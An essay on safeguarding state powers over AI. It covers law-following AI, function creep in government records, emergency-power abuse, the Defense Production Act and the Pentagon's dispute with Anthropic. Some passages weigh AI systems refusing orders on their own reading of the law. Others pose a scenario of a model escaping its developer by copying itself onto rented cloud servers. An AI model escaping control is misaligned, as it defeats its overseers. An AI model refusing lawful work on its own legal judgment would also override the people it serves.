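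Winter and Bullock would apply this to the government. Researchers would develop benchmarks for how reliably a model refuses illegal orders, and Congress would prohibit officials from using any system that scored too low. This would replace some of the protection lost when machines take over the work of soldiers and civil servants who could have refused such orders. It would also make purpose limits more valuable. If a statute allows chip records to be used only to prevent severe harm, an AI system that manages the records has a clear reason to refuse when someone asks which data centers a newspaper uses.

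Somebody has to decide what is illegal. If the system accepts whatever the government's lawyers tell it, a president only needs compliant lawyers to get around the limits. If it relies on its own reading of the law, its developer gains influence over what an elected government can do. The system could refuse outright only when an order is plainly unlawful, and pause to ask for a court's opinion when the question is contested. This approach would block an order to falsify election results but let many subtler abuses through.

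Law-following AI has little basis for refusing to help with an abuse that is legal. Suppose an official gives an AI system a list of companies whose executives donated to the opposition and asks it to check their safety filings. Each check may be legal, and the system may never learn how the official chose the companies. A legislature can also legalize an abuse before anyone orders it. The AI workforce loyal to a single leader that Forethought worries about could therefore help that leader abuse power while obeying every law.

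*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) argues that laws written for people may be inadequate for actions that are harmless on a human scale but harmful when AI performs them at superhuman speed or scale. For example, a police officer is allowed to watch a public street, but lawmakers never had to consider an officer who could watch every street at once. The paper adds that many laws depend on a person's intent, a concept that is difficult to apply to an AI system. A government that wants law-following AI to protect its citizens will therefore have to update some of the laws that the AI follows.

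### Vermeule's objection

Adrian Vermeule, a law professor at Harvard, thinks that constitutional designers often worry too much about official abuse. In *The Constitution of Risk* (2014), he argues that a precaution against one political risk can create or worsen others, so designers should weigh the risks together. A rule that stops a president from acting alone may prevent tyranny, but also a response to an epidemic. Precautions can be futile if a determined government ignores them. They can also backfire, because people who have watched a constrained government fail may welcome a leader who promises to remove the limits. Sometimes it is better to let officials act and punish abuse afterwards.

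Some framers of the US Constitution reasoned similarly. The opinion in *Slaughter* recounts that one delegate called a single president "the foetus of monarchy", and that James Wilson replied that a single president would be the best safeguard against tyranny. Many states had tried weak governors after independence, and critics blamed that weakness for feeble government. The comparable fear for AI is that a law with too many safeguards lets a catastrophe happen, and a frightened legislature then gives the executive everything it asks for.

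Vermeule is right that safeguards have drawbacks, and the best way to answer him is to weigh every risk, as he does. The result depends on the safeguard. Publishing the rules, deleting old records and treating companies alike would rarely delay the response to a dangerous model, but requiring proof of an imminent catastrophe before any action might delay it badly. His argument is therefore a good reason to avoid the strict limits in the table above, though it does little to support having no limits at all.

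An official deciding during a crisis how much power to keep will probably overrate the need for it. Legislators who write the rules years earlier don't know which party will hold the office, so they have more reason to take seriously both the danger of a crisis and the danger that the power will be abused. They will make mistakes, but a later legislature can relax a rule that proves too strict, whereas voters may be unable to remove an entrenched ruler. This does not settle every case, because a rule that is too strict can also cause irreversible harm, such as deaths in a pandemic.

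Vermeule's preference for dealing with abuse afterwards is reasonable when the official will still have to answer to courts and voters. A company whose model is wrongly blocked for a week, for example, can sue, and the government can compensate it. But if an agency wrongly blocks a service that the opposition relies on during the last week of a campaign, compensation will not change the election result, and the winner may appoint the judges who hear the case. Orders that could affect an election therefore justify a longer wait for advance approval than most other uses of the same power.

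## How often state tools have been turned to other purposes

Every limit on a governance tool slows down honest officials, so how strict the limits should be depends partly on how often officials turn tools to other purposes. A testing body or a chip registry needs only light safeguards if this almost never happens, but planners should design for it if it eventually happens to most tools.

### How a tool changes its purpose

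Repurposing is often gradual, and scholars of surveillance call this function creep. *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) defines it as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in what a data-processing system properly does. Growth alone doesn't meet this definition. A city that puts traffic cameras on more roads is still using them for traffic, but if the police start using the pictures to work out who attended a meeting, the system has a new purpose, even if no single step looked like a big change.

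Political scientists use a wider term, conversion, for cases in which an institution keeps its form while people redirect it to new aims (Streeck and Thelen 2005, *Beyond Continuity*). Thelen (2013), in *Comment les institutions évoluent*, pairs conversion with layering, in which people add new parts to an institution without removing the old ones. Conversion can be benign. In 1897 the German government strengthened craft apprenticeships partly to prop up a conservative class of artisans against the labour movement, and decades later the unions were helping to run the training system that grew out of them. The renaming of AI safety institutes may or may not turn out to be a conversion.

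A tool can also become more dangerous while its official purpose stays the same. Verfassungsblog's *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (2022) names two ways this can happen, in addition to function creep. With altered affordances, new technology lets officials do far more under an old power, as when software becomes able to search every recording the police have made. With a safeguard rollback, the state removes the protections around a power it keeps. The post opens with an official committee that thought it "hardly thinkable" to extend the surveillance powers in a terrorism law to serious crime in general.

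State tools usually acquire new purposes through undramatic steps. An agency collects a little more detail than its task needs, because adding a column takes almost no effort. Someone with a new problem notices the records, often during a crisis. Lawyers find a reading of the statute that allows the new use, or the legislature suspends the clause that forbids it. Technicians then re-sort the records or link them to another set, and the next request is easier because most of the work is done. The Danish police now use their DNA database in every type of investigation. It grew to hold the profiles of more than 110,000 people, and police forces across the European Union can order searches in it.

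### The Dutch population registers

Before the Second World War, the Netherlands had one of the best population registers in Europe. Municipalities kept a card for each resident, which moved with the person from town to town and recorded their religion among other details. Jacob Lentz, the civil servant who ran the national inspectorate, also designed an identity card that was very hard to forge. The Dutch government rejected it in March 1940 because it seemed to treat every citizen as a potential criminal. Germany invaded in May, and the occupiers adopted Lentz's card and began issuing it in 1941.

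In January 1941 the German occupiers of the Netherlands ordered everyone with at least one Jewish grandparent to register. Clerks could check the forms against the cards they already held. The registration produced a list of 160,820 people, of whom the Germans classed 140,552 as fully Jewish. Amsterdam officials drew a map of the city for the occupiers, with one dot for every ten Jewish residents. The Germans deported about 107,000 people from the country, and only about 5,000 of them survived.

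About 73% of Jews in the Netherlands died, against 40% in Belgium and 25% in France. In *The Dark Side of Numbers* (2001), the statistician William Seltzer and the historian Margo Anderson say they think the registers help to explain the difference. It is hard to say how much, because the three countries also differed in how the Germans governed them and in how easily people could hide or escape. Marnix Croes and Peter Tammes later found that survival varied widely between Dutch municipalities, although all of them kept the same kind of cards. The zeal of local police and the help of neighbours must therefore have mattered a great deal too.

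The Dutch case is also relevant to the argument that refusing to build a tool gains time. Refusing the identity card gained very little, because the registers and the card's design already existed, as did a man eager to carry it out. Leaving religion off the registry cards years earlier might have gained useful time. Members of the resistance understood how important the records were, and in March 1943, eight months after the deportations began, they set fire to the Amsterdam registry and destroyed about 15% of its cards.

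### The 1940 census and Japanese Americans

Invasion is an extreme way for control of a state tool to change hands, and a tool can be turned to other purposes even when control does not change. The same elected US government that took the 1940 census used it against some of the people it had counted.

Two days after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on December 7, 1941, the Census Bureau published its first special report on the Japanese American population. Within the week it had counts for counties on the Pacific coast. It could do this quickly because the answers were already on punch cards. In February 1942, after President Roosevelt authorized the army to remove people from military areas, the Bureau sent Calvert Dedrick, a senior statistician, to help the army in San Francisco. His tables showed how many Japanese Americans lived in each small area, in some cities down to the block. The army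 later described the census as the "most important single source of information" it had before the removal. The army sent about 120,000 people to camps, roughly two-thirds of them US citizens.

None of this broke the confidentiality law, which protected individuals' answers and allowed the Bureau to publish totals. For many years the Bureau cited the law as proof that it had behaved properly. But an army can plan to empty a neighbourhood using only the number of people on each block, then get the names when residents report. A purpose limit that applies only to personal records would not have covered the most harmful use.

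The Census Bureau also disclosed names. In March 1942 Congress passed the Second War Powers Act, which let other departments obtain confidential census records. Seltzer and Anderson found documents showing that in August 1943 the Bureau gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of 79 people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area, about a week after the request. The disclosure was legal at the time, but the public did not learn of it until Seltzer and Anderson published their findings in 2007.

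### Tax records and deportation

Confidentiality law is much stronger today, though a recent dispute shows what it can and can't stop. Congress tightened the rules on American tax records in 1976, after President Nixon had tried to use the records against his enemies. It is a crime for an official to disclose a tax return without legal authority. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) relied on this protection when it encouraged immigrants without legal status to file returns, and many did, giving their home addresses.

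In April 2025 the Treasury agreed to share taxpayers' addresses with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which carries out deportations. The government relied on the 1976 law's exception for criminal investigations. The acting head of the IRS resigned soon afterwards. ICE then requested the addresses of about 1.28 million people, and in August the IRS supplied about 47,000, under 4%. A federal judge had declined to block the agreement in May, finding that its terms fitted the exception. In November another judge reviewed the actual handover and halted further sharing, finding that the IRS had probably broken the law.

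So the law slowed the new use and gave people a way to challenge it, but the addresses had already been shared. This is a considerable weakness of any remedy that comes after information has been passed on. A court can order an agency to let a blocked model back on the market, but officials who have seen somebody's address will still know it.

Companies repurpose government records too. Landlords and employers run automated checks on criminal records that courts and police kept for their own work. Lageson (2026), in *Criminal Data Function Creep*, traces specific harms to this reuse. A public chip registry would limit what officials could hide, but it would also invite reuse by competitors or by anyone looking for a data center to attack.

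### Records and agencies that kept their purpose

Many institutions have kept to their original purpose. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes in confidence to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can take away a pilot's license, pays for the system, but NASA runs it and removes names from the reports. The FAA has agreed not to use the reports for enforcement, except after accidents or crimes. NASA has received more than two million reports and says it has never revealed who sent one. The arrangement has lasted through nine changes of president and repeated aviation scandals in which the names would have been useful.

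The Census Bureau also has a better record since its wartime exception lapsed in 1947. In 1961 the Supreme Court held that a federal agency could demand the copies of census forms that companies kept in their own files. Congress barred such demands the next year. Theories of function creep rarely address cases like this, in which a legislature notices a new use of old records and stops it.

Other cases are hard to classify. Sweden has kept blood samples from almost every baby born there since 1975, for medical testing and research. In 2003, 28 years after the collection began, the police obtained a sample to help identify the man who had murdered the foreign minister, Anna Lindh. Some people would call this a serious breach of a medical promise, and others a sensible exception.

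### Why nobody has a reliable rate

Nobody has a reliable estimate of how often governments repurpose their tools. To produce one, researchers would have to choose a set of registers, agencies and powers without regard to what became of them, then check whether each was repurposed. According to *Creep and normalisation*, even criminologists' work on how extraordinary powers spread into ordinary justice is underdeveloped.

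Famous cases are a poor guide to how often state tools are misused, because people write more about abuses. Suppose officials seriously misuse 20 of a country's 1,000 registers. If historians write about 18 of those 20 but only 10 of the other 980, 64% of the 28 histories will describe misuse, even though officials misused only 2% of the registers.

But secrecy creates the opposite bias, since surveillance done well produces few complaints. If Seltzer and Anderson hadn't gone through old correspondence, the Census Bureau's transfer of 79 names in 1943 would still be unknown, and the Bureau would still appear to have kept its promise. We have no good way to tell which bias is larger. It probably varies with the tool, because a shutdown order is much harder to hide than a database search.

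The answer also depends on what people count. Writing for the AI Now Institute, Kornweitz argues that function creep is normal for algorithmic systems, because they are easy to alter and entangled with politics, and that scholars are wrong to treat it as an exception. This is plausible if any new use counts, since most databases that last for decades acquire new uses, many of them welcome, such as medical research. Koops asks why people call some of these changes creep and others innovation, and the word "creep" carries a judgment. Repurposing in the broad sense may well be normal, but a planner can infer little from that about how often it does serious harm.

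If a register has a 1% chance of serious misuse each year, the chance of at least one serious misuse over 50 years is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. Misuse that looks exceptional in a single year might not look exceptional over a lifetime. Fifty years without serious misuse is also weak evidence that the risk is low, because that record is statistically compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a yearly risk of almost 6%.

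Even that calculation assumes every year is alike. The Dutch cards had a fine record until 1940 because the officials who held them did not want to hurt the people listed on them. We can learn something about ordinary carelessness from years under a good controller, but very little about what a bad controller would do. For the test used earlier, the historical record is therefore a better guide to how large L can be than to the value of p.

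### Whether capable states protect democracy or dictators

Studies that compare whole countries avoid the problem of famous cases, but they address the broader question of whether capable states keep democracies alive, keep dictators in office, or do both. Andersen, Møller and Skaaning (2014), in *The State-Democracy Nexus*, treat the state as an instrument that may stabilize any regime, so its effect on people's rights depends on who holds power. If nothing else mattered, the value of a tool that strengthened the state would depend entirely on who controlled it.

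Later results are more encouraging. Andersen and Doucette (2020), in *State First?*, studied democracies in up to 119 countries between 1789 and 2015. They distinguished control of territory, measured as the share of the country that the government effectively rules, from bureaucratic quality, meaning that officials apply the law rigorously and impartially. People often lump the two together as a strong state. They measured both at each country's first transition to democracy, so that the democracy's later fate could not have affected the scores, and used regressions to test whether these scores predicted which democracies broke down and which became more democratic.

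The table gives their estimates for moving from the bottom of each scale to the top, with every control included. The estimates for breakdown cover 104 countries, and those for the level of democracy cover 103. The ranges are 95% intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| At the first transition | Change in the yearly chance of breakdown | Change in the level of democracy, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
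|---|---|---|
| Territorial control | −2.9 points (−9.2 to +3.4) | +0.09 (−0.07 to +0.24) |
| Bureaucratic quality | −5.9 points (−9.0 to −2.8) | +0.30 (+0.19 to +0.42) |

The effect of bureaucratic quality is large. No country moves from one end of the scale to the other, but cutting the yearly risk of breakdown from 5% to 2% would raise a democracy's chance of lasting ten years from about 60% to 82%. Andersen and Doucette explain this partly by arguing that politicians have less to fear from defeat, and less reason to seize the state, if officials will treat everyone alike whoever wins. Their result for territorial control doesn't establish that it has no effect, because the uncertainty interval includes a benefit as large as the one for bureaucratic quality.

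Most democracies that have failed recently were undermined by their own leaders, and the kind of capacity a state has affects this risk too. *State Institutions at the Forefront of Democratic Resilience* (Kelemen and Knutsen, 2026) summarizes research by Andersen, Knutsen and Skaaning, using data going back to 1789, which found that merit-based hiring, impartiality and predictable law made it harder for elected incumbents to dismantle democracy. These qualities did not protect against coups. Military strength and territorial control did not make either kind of breakdown less likely.

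Dictators also benefit personally from state capacity. In *The Double-Edged Sword*, Andersson and Teorell (2025) examined 47 autocracies from 1800 to 2012 and found that rulers of stronger states stayed in office longer, but their regimes were more likely to give way to democracy. They argue that rivals who can't hope to overthrow a strong ruler by force start supporting peaceful change instead. In 460 elections across 110 authoritarian regimes between 1974 and 2012, incumbents in more capable states also lost less often, but democratic change was more likely.

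The form of state capacity matters in autocracies too. Hanson (2018), in *State Capacity and the Resilience of Electoral Authoritarianism*, finds "no single relationship" between capacity and regime survival. South Korea before 1987 and Malaysia before 2008 both had capable states, but in Malaysia the ruling party and the state had largely fused. A ruling party has difficulty penetrating a rule-bound bureaucracy, whereas a corrupt bureaucracy can be obedient and efficient at rigging an election. Hanson also notes that rulers can use credit and licensing to punish opponents instead of repressing them openly. A power to license AI models would be well suited to punishing opponents in this way.

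Nobody can observe state capacity directly, so these studies rely on substitutes. Some researchers use tax revenue, some use expert ratings, and some count how regularly a country takes a census, which means that the tool that helped the army in 1942 is treated as a sign of good administration. Vaccaro compared the measures and found that swapping one for another can lead to completely different interpretations. The Niskanen Center's *The numbers show governments that follow the law are actually stronger* reports that leaders who break the rules tend to have less capable governments, in democracies and autocracies alike. But if a measure of capacity gives higher scores for impartial administration, some of that link results from how capacity was measured.

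The most useful finding for AI is that impartial officials protect democracy, while greater state reach does not reliably do so. A testing body with secure, merit-based jobs adds some of this protective capacity. A chip registry adds reach, so its safety depends on who runs it. The effect sizes don't carry over to AI, because a few hundred engineers barely change the character of a whole state. Impartiality can also change. Andersen and Doucette found that later gains in bureaucratic quality were also associated with fewer democratic breakdowns, which implies that losses were associated with more. A leader who plans to misuse a testing body has good reason to replace its staff first, and that may be the first sign voters see.

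## Emergency powers and the record of their abuse

Emergency powers are the hardest governance tool to build safely because a leader may only have to sign an order to misuse them, whereas misusing a testing body first requires replacing its staff, which takes months. The speed and freedom from checks that would help a government stop a dangerous AI system would help an abuser just as much.

Mengesha and colleagues imagine an unreleased model that copies itself onto rented cloud servers. To stop it, officials would need access to the companies that own the servers and the authority to order a shutdown, possibly before anyone could prove what the model was doing. The power to act quickly and without proof would also help an official who wanted to silence an opposition party's AI service. Winter and Bullock observe that forcing a company to modify its model looks like an abuse in a contract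 dispute but could be the right step in a genuine emergency.

The pilot by Mengesha and colleagues suggests that governments would need some of these powers only in the worst cases. When they set aside everything that a less severe catastrophe would also require, only the ability to contain chips, models, deployed systems and infrastructure was left. Such a power does good only in the rare year when disaster threatens, but a bad controller could misuse it in any year. Suppose that, in a given year, there is an 80% chance that the controller is good, a 1% chance of a disaster the power could stop, and a 20% chance that a bad controller would misuse it. If G is the harm the disaster would do and L is the harm the abuse would do, the expected good is 0.8 × 0.01 × G and the expected harm is 0.2 × 0.2 × L, so the power is worth having only if G is more than five times L. A power meant to stop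 a pandemic could pass that test easily, but one meant to stop online fraud would probably fail.

### Emergencies and democratic decline

In *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* (2024), the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt count at least 137 countries that declared a state of emergency between 1985 and 2014. About 90% of constitutions have rules for emergencies.

Lührmann and Rooney (2020), in *Autocratization by Decree*, followed sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. An earlier edition of the paper, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), put the figure at 59%. Lührmann and Rooney describe their method in *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (Good Authority, 2019). They took 54 episodes of substantial decline from a database in which more than 3,000 experts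 rate countries' democracies, matched them with two lists of declared emergencies, and controlled for factors such as economic development and inequality. When a decline coincided with an emergency, democracy later collapsed in 86% of cases.

The 75% is a relative increase in a small risk. Sixty democracies over 43 years make at most 2,580 country-years, so the 54 episodes of decline began in roughly 2% of them, or somewhat more. Raising a 2% risk by 75% gives 3.5%. Most emergencies in democracies therefore end without lasting damage, though few people who considered what they might lose would accept even a 3.5% risk each year.

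It is much less clear that emergencies cause the decline. Leaders who already want to dismantle democracy may declare more of them. Suppose one democracy in ten has such a leader, and that a decline begins in 12% of those leaders' years in office but only 1% of other leaders' years. Suppose also that the would-be autocrats govern under an emergency a quarter of the time, and the others a tenth of the time. A decline then begins in 3.4% of emergency years and 1.9% of other years. The rate is about 75% higher in emergency years, even though the emergencies in this example do no harm. Controlling for development and inequality doesn't solve the problem, because neither measures what a leader intends. Lührmann and Rooney acknowledged the difficulty in their first edition, where they compared an emergency to a fever, which can be a symptom of an illness and also make it worse.

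*The abuse of emergency provisions* (Peltz) examined consolidated democracies between 1973 and 2018. Emergencies declared after natural disasters were not associated with democratic decline, but those declared after man-made domestic events were. If emergency powers were harmful in themselves, natural disasters should have led to some decline too. Perhaps a riot, unlike a flood, gives a leader enemies to blame, or perhaps flood emergencies are shorter and more local. An AI emergency would usually be man-made, with a company or a foreign rival to blame, so it seems closer to the kind associated with decline.

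*Terrorism and Democratic Recession*, an essay in the University of Chicago Law Review, considers three ways terrorist attacks could weaken democracy and tentatively concludes that emergency powers matter less than the security apparatus a state builds in response and the populist politics that follow. On this view, a surveillance office that outlasts a crisis could do more damage than the emergency order that created it.

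Case studies show how leaders exploit emergencies. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Autocratization and States of Emergency in Comparative Perspective* examines South Korea, India, Hungary, Venezuela and Turkey, where democracy declined after at least fifteen stable years. Turkey's government used the emergency that followed a failed coup in 2016 to purge judges, academics and civil servants, and it changed the constitution while the opposition could barely campaign. Because the institute chose countries where democracy had declined, its cases cannot show how often leaders exploit emergencies.

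### How often governments break emergency law

*Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) checked 853 emergency declarations against the rules in each country's own constitution and classified 115, about 13%, as unlawful. A government could break the rules by declaring an emergency without proper grounds, by exceeding its powers during one, or by letting it run too long. Unlawful emergencies were more common in autocracies, after political turmoil, and where the constitution listed more grounds for declaring one.

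This is the closest available measure to a rate of abuse, but it leaves out legal abuses. Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary, for example, repeatedly amended the constitution's emergency provisions. From 2015 it governed under a series of emergencies over migration, Covid-19 and the war in Ukraine, and it often used the emergency powers for unrelated purposes.

The pandemic was a useful test because nearly every country faced the same threat at the same time, so differences in the threat explain less of what governments did. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026), in *Covid and the Constitution*, found that unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely among democracies, so a good democratic record did not guarantee lawful behaviour. The risk was also higher in countries with better rule of law and in those with more permissive emergency provisions. Democracies may have had more known breaches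 partly because their courts and journalists look for them, and because autocrats have fewer legal limits to break.

The abuses don't seem to have made people much safer. In *Worth the Sacrifice?*, Maerz, Lührmann and colleagues (2020) found no relationship between a government's violations of democratic standards and the country's Covid-19 death rate. The finding is weaker than it sounds because they were writing in September 2020, when many countries were still counting deaths badly.

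Bjørnskov and Voigt have also studied natural disasters, because governments cannot stage them as a pretext for taking emergency powers. Their data cover up to 122 countries from 1990 to 2011. Among disasters that affected similar numbers of people, more people died in countries whose constitutions gave the executive greater emergency powers. They suspect that governments use these powers for other ends, such as censoring criticism. But constitutions are not assigned at random, and a country with turbulent politics might have both a powerful president and poor rescue services. The pattern also held whether or not the government had declared an emergency, which would be odd if the use of these powers caused the extra deaths.

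Researchers disagree about whether legal safeguards help. Peltz found less abuse in countries with an independent high court, an opposition able to investigate the government, and well-designed emergency provisions. According to a post on Verfassungsblog, there is no strong sign that constitutional safeguards limit abuse. The post contrasts Mexico, which has declared an emergency only once, in 1942, with Egypt, which has spent long periods under emergency rule despite its safeguards. Mexico's record is weak evidence for its current safeguards, though, because they date from 2011, when the country had already gone almost seventy years without an emergency.

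### Whether emergency powers shrink back

Even an honest government might keep some of its emergency powers after the danger has passed. The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that American government grew like a ratchet in the twentieth century, expanding suddenly in each world war and in the Great Depression, then retreating only part of the way. After each crisis, it remained larger than it would have been without the crisis. For example, if a government's size was 100 before a war and growing by 2% a year, it would have reached about 110 after five years. If it instead jumped to 200 and fell back to 130 by then, the crisis added about 20.

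Higgs cared more about what governments may do than about how much they spend. Conscripting soldiers extends the state's authority in a way that hiring them does not, and it hides part of the cost, which doesn't appear on anyone's tax bill. After a crisis, the new agencies and legal precedents remain. People have also seen the government run things it never ran before, and many come to think of this as normal.

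Posner and Vermeule (2003), in *Accommodating emergencies*, dispute a civil libertarian version of the theory, in which each emergency leaves the president with more power and citizens with fewer rights. They object that nobody has explained why power should rise so easily but be unable to fall. Citizens who foresaw a permanent loss of rights would be unlikely to keep agreeing to "temporary" measures. They think long-term changes in technology and population explain the growth of executive power better than emergencies do, and they point out that individual rights have expanded over the same period.

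*Emergencies and Political Change* (2004) argues that lasting change after an emergency is not necessarily bad. It credits the Civil War with the end of slavery and the Depression with social security and labour regulation. It also argues that fear can make people take seriously a danger they had ignored. An AI disaster might similarly give a legislature the will to pass a sensible safety law that companies had blocked for years.

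Their demand for a mechanism is fair, and Higgs partly meets it with his account of how beliefs change, though beliefs are hard to measure. A simpler mechanism is the legal default, which determines what happens if nobody acts. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 allowed Congress to end a president's emergency by a vote that the president could not veto. A 1983 Supreme Court decision made such votes unconstitutional, so Congress now has to overcome a veto, as it does when repealing a law. In 2019 both chambers voted to end the emergency President Trump had declared to fund a border wall, but he vetoed the resolution and the House could not override him. The emergency President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 is still in force because every president since has renewed it.

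The record looks better when emergency powers lapse unless the legislature renews them. The Defense Production Act of 1950 originally let the president requisition property and control wages and prices. Congress let those parts expire in 1953, as the Korean War ended. But an expiry date does not always work, as the PATRIOT Act showed. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, France declared an emergency for 12 days, then kept renewing it until 2017, when parliament wrote several of the powers into ordinary law. Emergency powers therefore outlast the emergency in some cases but not others, and the people who write an emergency law can influence whether they do.

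### The Defense Production Act

Under the surviving parts of the Defense Production Act, the president can make companies accept government orders and fill them before anyone else's, and can allocate materials, services and facilities. The government can also use loans and purchases to expand the production of goods it needs, and can demand information from industry. The Act has been moving away from its original purpose for decades, mostly to public approval. Its definition of "national defense" now covers energy, disaster preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure as well as weapons, and presidents used it to get ventilators in 2020 and infant formula in 2022.

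In October 2023 President Biden used the Act's information powers on AI developers. An executive order required companies to tell the government when they were training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, more than any known model had used at the time. They also had to report how they protected the model's weights and the results of their safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power. The order created a reporting channel and the beginnings of a compute registry without a vote in Congress.

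Winter and Bullock report that the affected companies did not object to the basic idea when the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule, although OpenAI and Anthropic suggested changes to what they would report and how often. Some conservatives objected to the legal basis, arguing that Congress had written the Act to help the government obtain supplies for national defense, and that the government was not buying anything. If officials could demand test results from AI companies because AI matters to security, they could make similar demands of almost any industry. Supporters could answer that the Commerce Department had long used the Act for compulsory surveys of industries important to defense, and that it needs information from companies to assess an industry.

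No court settled the argument, because President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The episode supports both sides of the wider debate. The reporting duty was light, but it rested on a broad reading of an old emergency law that a successor could have stretched further. In 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Act to make Anthropic lift restrictions on its models.

The Defense Production Act would also make it easier for a government to speed up AI development in an emergency than to halt it. A president who wanted to race could order cloud companies to give a national project first claim on their chips, which is close to what Congress intended when it let the government put its own orders first. But the Act contains no clear power to shut down a dangerous model, so a president would have to argue that the power to allocate facilities includes the power to leave them idle.

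### What the tariff ruling did and did not limit

In February 2026 the Supreme Court showed that judges will sometimes reject a broad reading of an emergency law. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat "regulate" imports. In 2025 President Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and used the Act to impose tariffs on most of the world. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* the Court ruled 6–3 that the Act does not authorize tariffs. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that tariffs are a form of tax, that the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, and that Congress would have said so plainly if it had meant to give that power to the president.

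*Learning Resources* is good news for anyone worried about a president stretching a vague statute to cover AI. But the majority decided what the Act allowed and did not question whether trade deficits, which the country had run for decades, were an emergency. If Congress gave the president a clear power to shut down AI models in an emergency, the court's reasoning would do little to stop a president from inventing one. An AI law would need to define an emergency by facts that a court could check, such as a model operating outside its developer's control.

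The ruling also came about a year after the first tariffs, by which time importers had paid well over $100 billion. Refunds can repair much of that harm, unlike the harm from blocking a service just before an election. Within hours of losing, President Trump announced new tariffs under a different law, the Trade Act of 1974, which limited them to 150 days unless Congress extended them. The ruling did constrain him, but only because the next law available had a time limit.

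### Emergency powers written for AI

People who want emergency powers for AI usually start with a shutdown order, like the one in Ted Lieu's House bill. Mengesha and colleagues propose that governments also decide in advance who would detect the danger, which agency would be responsible for it, and which companies that agency could compel to help. In their pilot, some scenarios involving loss of control over AI required 12 of the 13 capabilities they rated, and none of the 12 had a substitute. A government that has the authority to order a shutdown but can't find the servers might therefore be able to enforce the order only against companies that are easy to find.

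Britain's Civil Contingencies Act of 2004 is a possible model. Ministers can make emergency regulations at once, but the regulations lapse within seven days of reaching Parliament unless both houses approve them. Even approved regulations lapse after 30 days, though ministers can then make new ones. During Covid-19, however, ministers did not use the Act and relied instead on public health laws that gave Parliament less control. Strict limits on one emergency power won't achieve much if officials can choose another with weaker limits, so an AI law would also have to say which older powers officials may no longer use for the same purpose.

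After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Bruce Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, proposed a way to make states of emergency harder to prolong. In *This Is Not a War*, a reply to critics, he warned of a "permanent and broad-scale destruction of fundamental rights". Under his "supermajoritarian escalator", the executive can act alone for a week or two. A simple majority of the legislature can then continue the emergency for about two months, and each renewal after that needs a larger majority, rising from 60% to 70% and then 80%.

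Suppose an AI model escapes its developer's control, and the president orders every large data center in the country to stop training AI models. The president's party holds 55 of the 100 seats in the legislature.

| Days since the order | Votes needed to continue | Opposition votes the president needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1–14 | None | None |
| 15–74 | 51 | None |
| 75–134 | 60 | 5 |
| 135–194 | 70 | 15 |
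| 195 onward, renewed every two months | 80 | 25 |

If the danger is real, many of the 45 opposition members will presumably vote to continue the order. If the president is using it to hurt companies that support the opposition, the president will struggle to win five opposition votes, and the order will end on day 74. The design relies on the president's opponents to recognize a false emergency, so nobody has to define an emergency precisely. Madison recommended using rival ambitions in the same way.

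But 74 days is a long time in AI, and more than enough to influence an election. The early stages would have to be much shorter, perhaps two days for the president alone and two weeks for a simple majority. The escalator might also end the halt too soon. An escaped model, unlike a flood, could be as dangerous after a year as on the first day, yet 21 members could end the halt or demand unrelated favours for keeping it. Ackerman answers that a lasting problem needs an ordinary law. For AI, the general halt could expire while a separate statute keeps the particular model off the market.

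A leader could also reset the required majority by declaring a new emergency whenever the old one became hard to renew, much as Orbán moved from migration to Covid-19 to Ukraine. The law could prevent this by counting any emergency that uses the same powers within a year as a continuation of the last one. Stopping a leader from changing the rule itself would be harder. Orbán's coalition had two-thirds of the seats, which was too few for a 70% vote but enough to amend the constitution and abolish the requirement. In the United States, an escalator in an ordinary statute would have the same weakness, because a later Congress could repeal it without a supermajority in the House.

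Few countries have tried anything like the escalator, which requires larger legislative majorities to keep extending an emergency. The share of constitutions that set a time limit on emergencies and require the legislature to approve an extension rose from about 19% in 1979 to about 36% in 2017, according to *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*. South Africa comes closest to the escalator. An emergency there lasts 21 days, and the National Assembly can first extend it by up to three months with a simple majority, but every later extension needs 60%.

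All these votes depend on legislators being able to reach the chamber. When President Yoon Suk-Yeol of South Korea declared martial law on the night of December 3, 2024, he sent soldiers to seize the National Assembly. Citizens filled the streets outside, parliamentary staff delayed the soldiers, and 190 of the 300 members got in and voted unanimously to end martial law less than three hours after it began. The Israel Democracy Institute also credits hesitation within the security forces, which a president commanding obedient machines would not face.

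## The supply-chain-risk designation of Anthropic and the courts

Governments can also pressure an AI company through their purchasing rules, without declaring an emergency. In early 2026 the US Department of Defense (which now calls itself the Department of War) used two laws about risky suppliers against Anthropic because the company would not let the military use its Claude models for every lawful purpose. The dispute did not involve any of the four tools for overseeing AI. But Anthropic argued that Congress had written both laws to stop spies and saboteurs, so its lawsuits tested whether judges would hold the government to a power's original purpose.

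### From "any lawful use" to a ban

Most of what the public knows about the dispute comes from *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Anthropic's terms of use had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could pick a target and attack it on its own.

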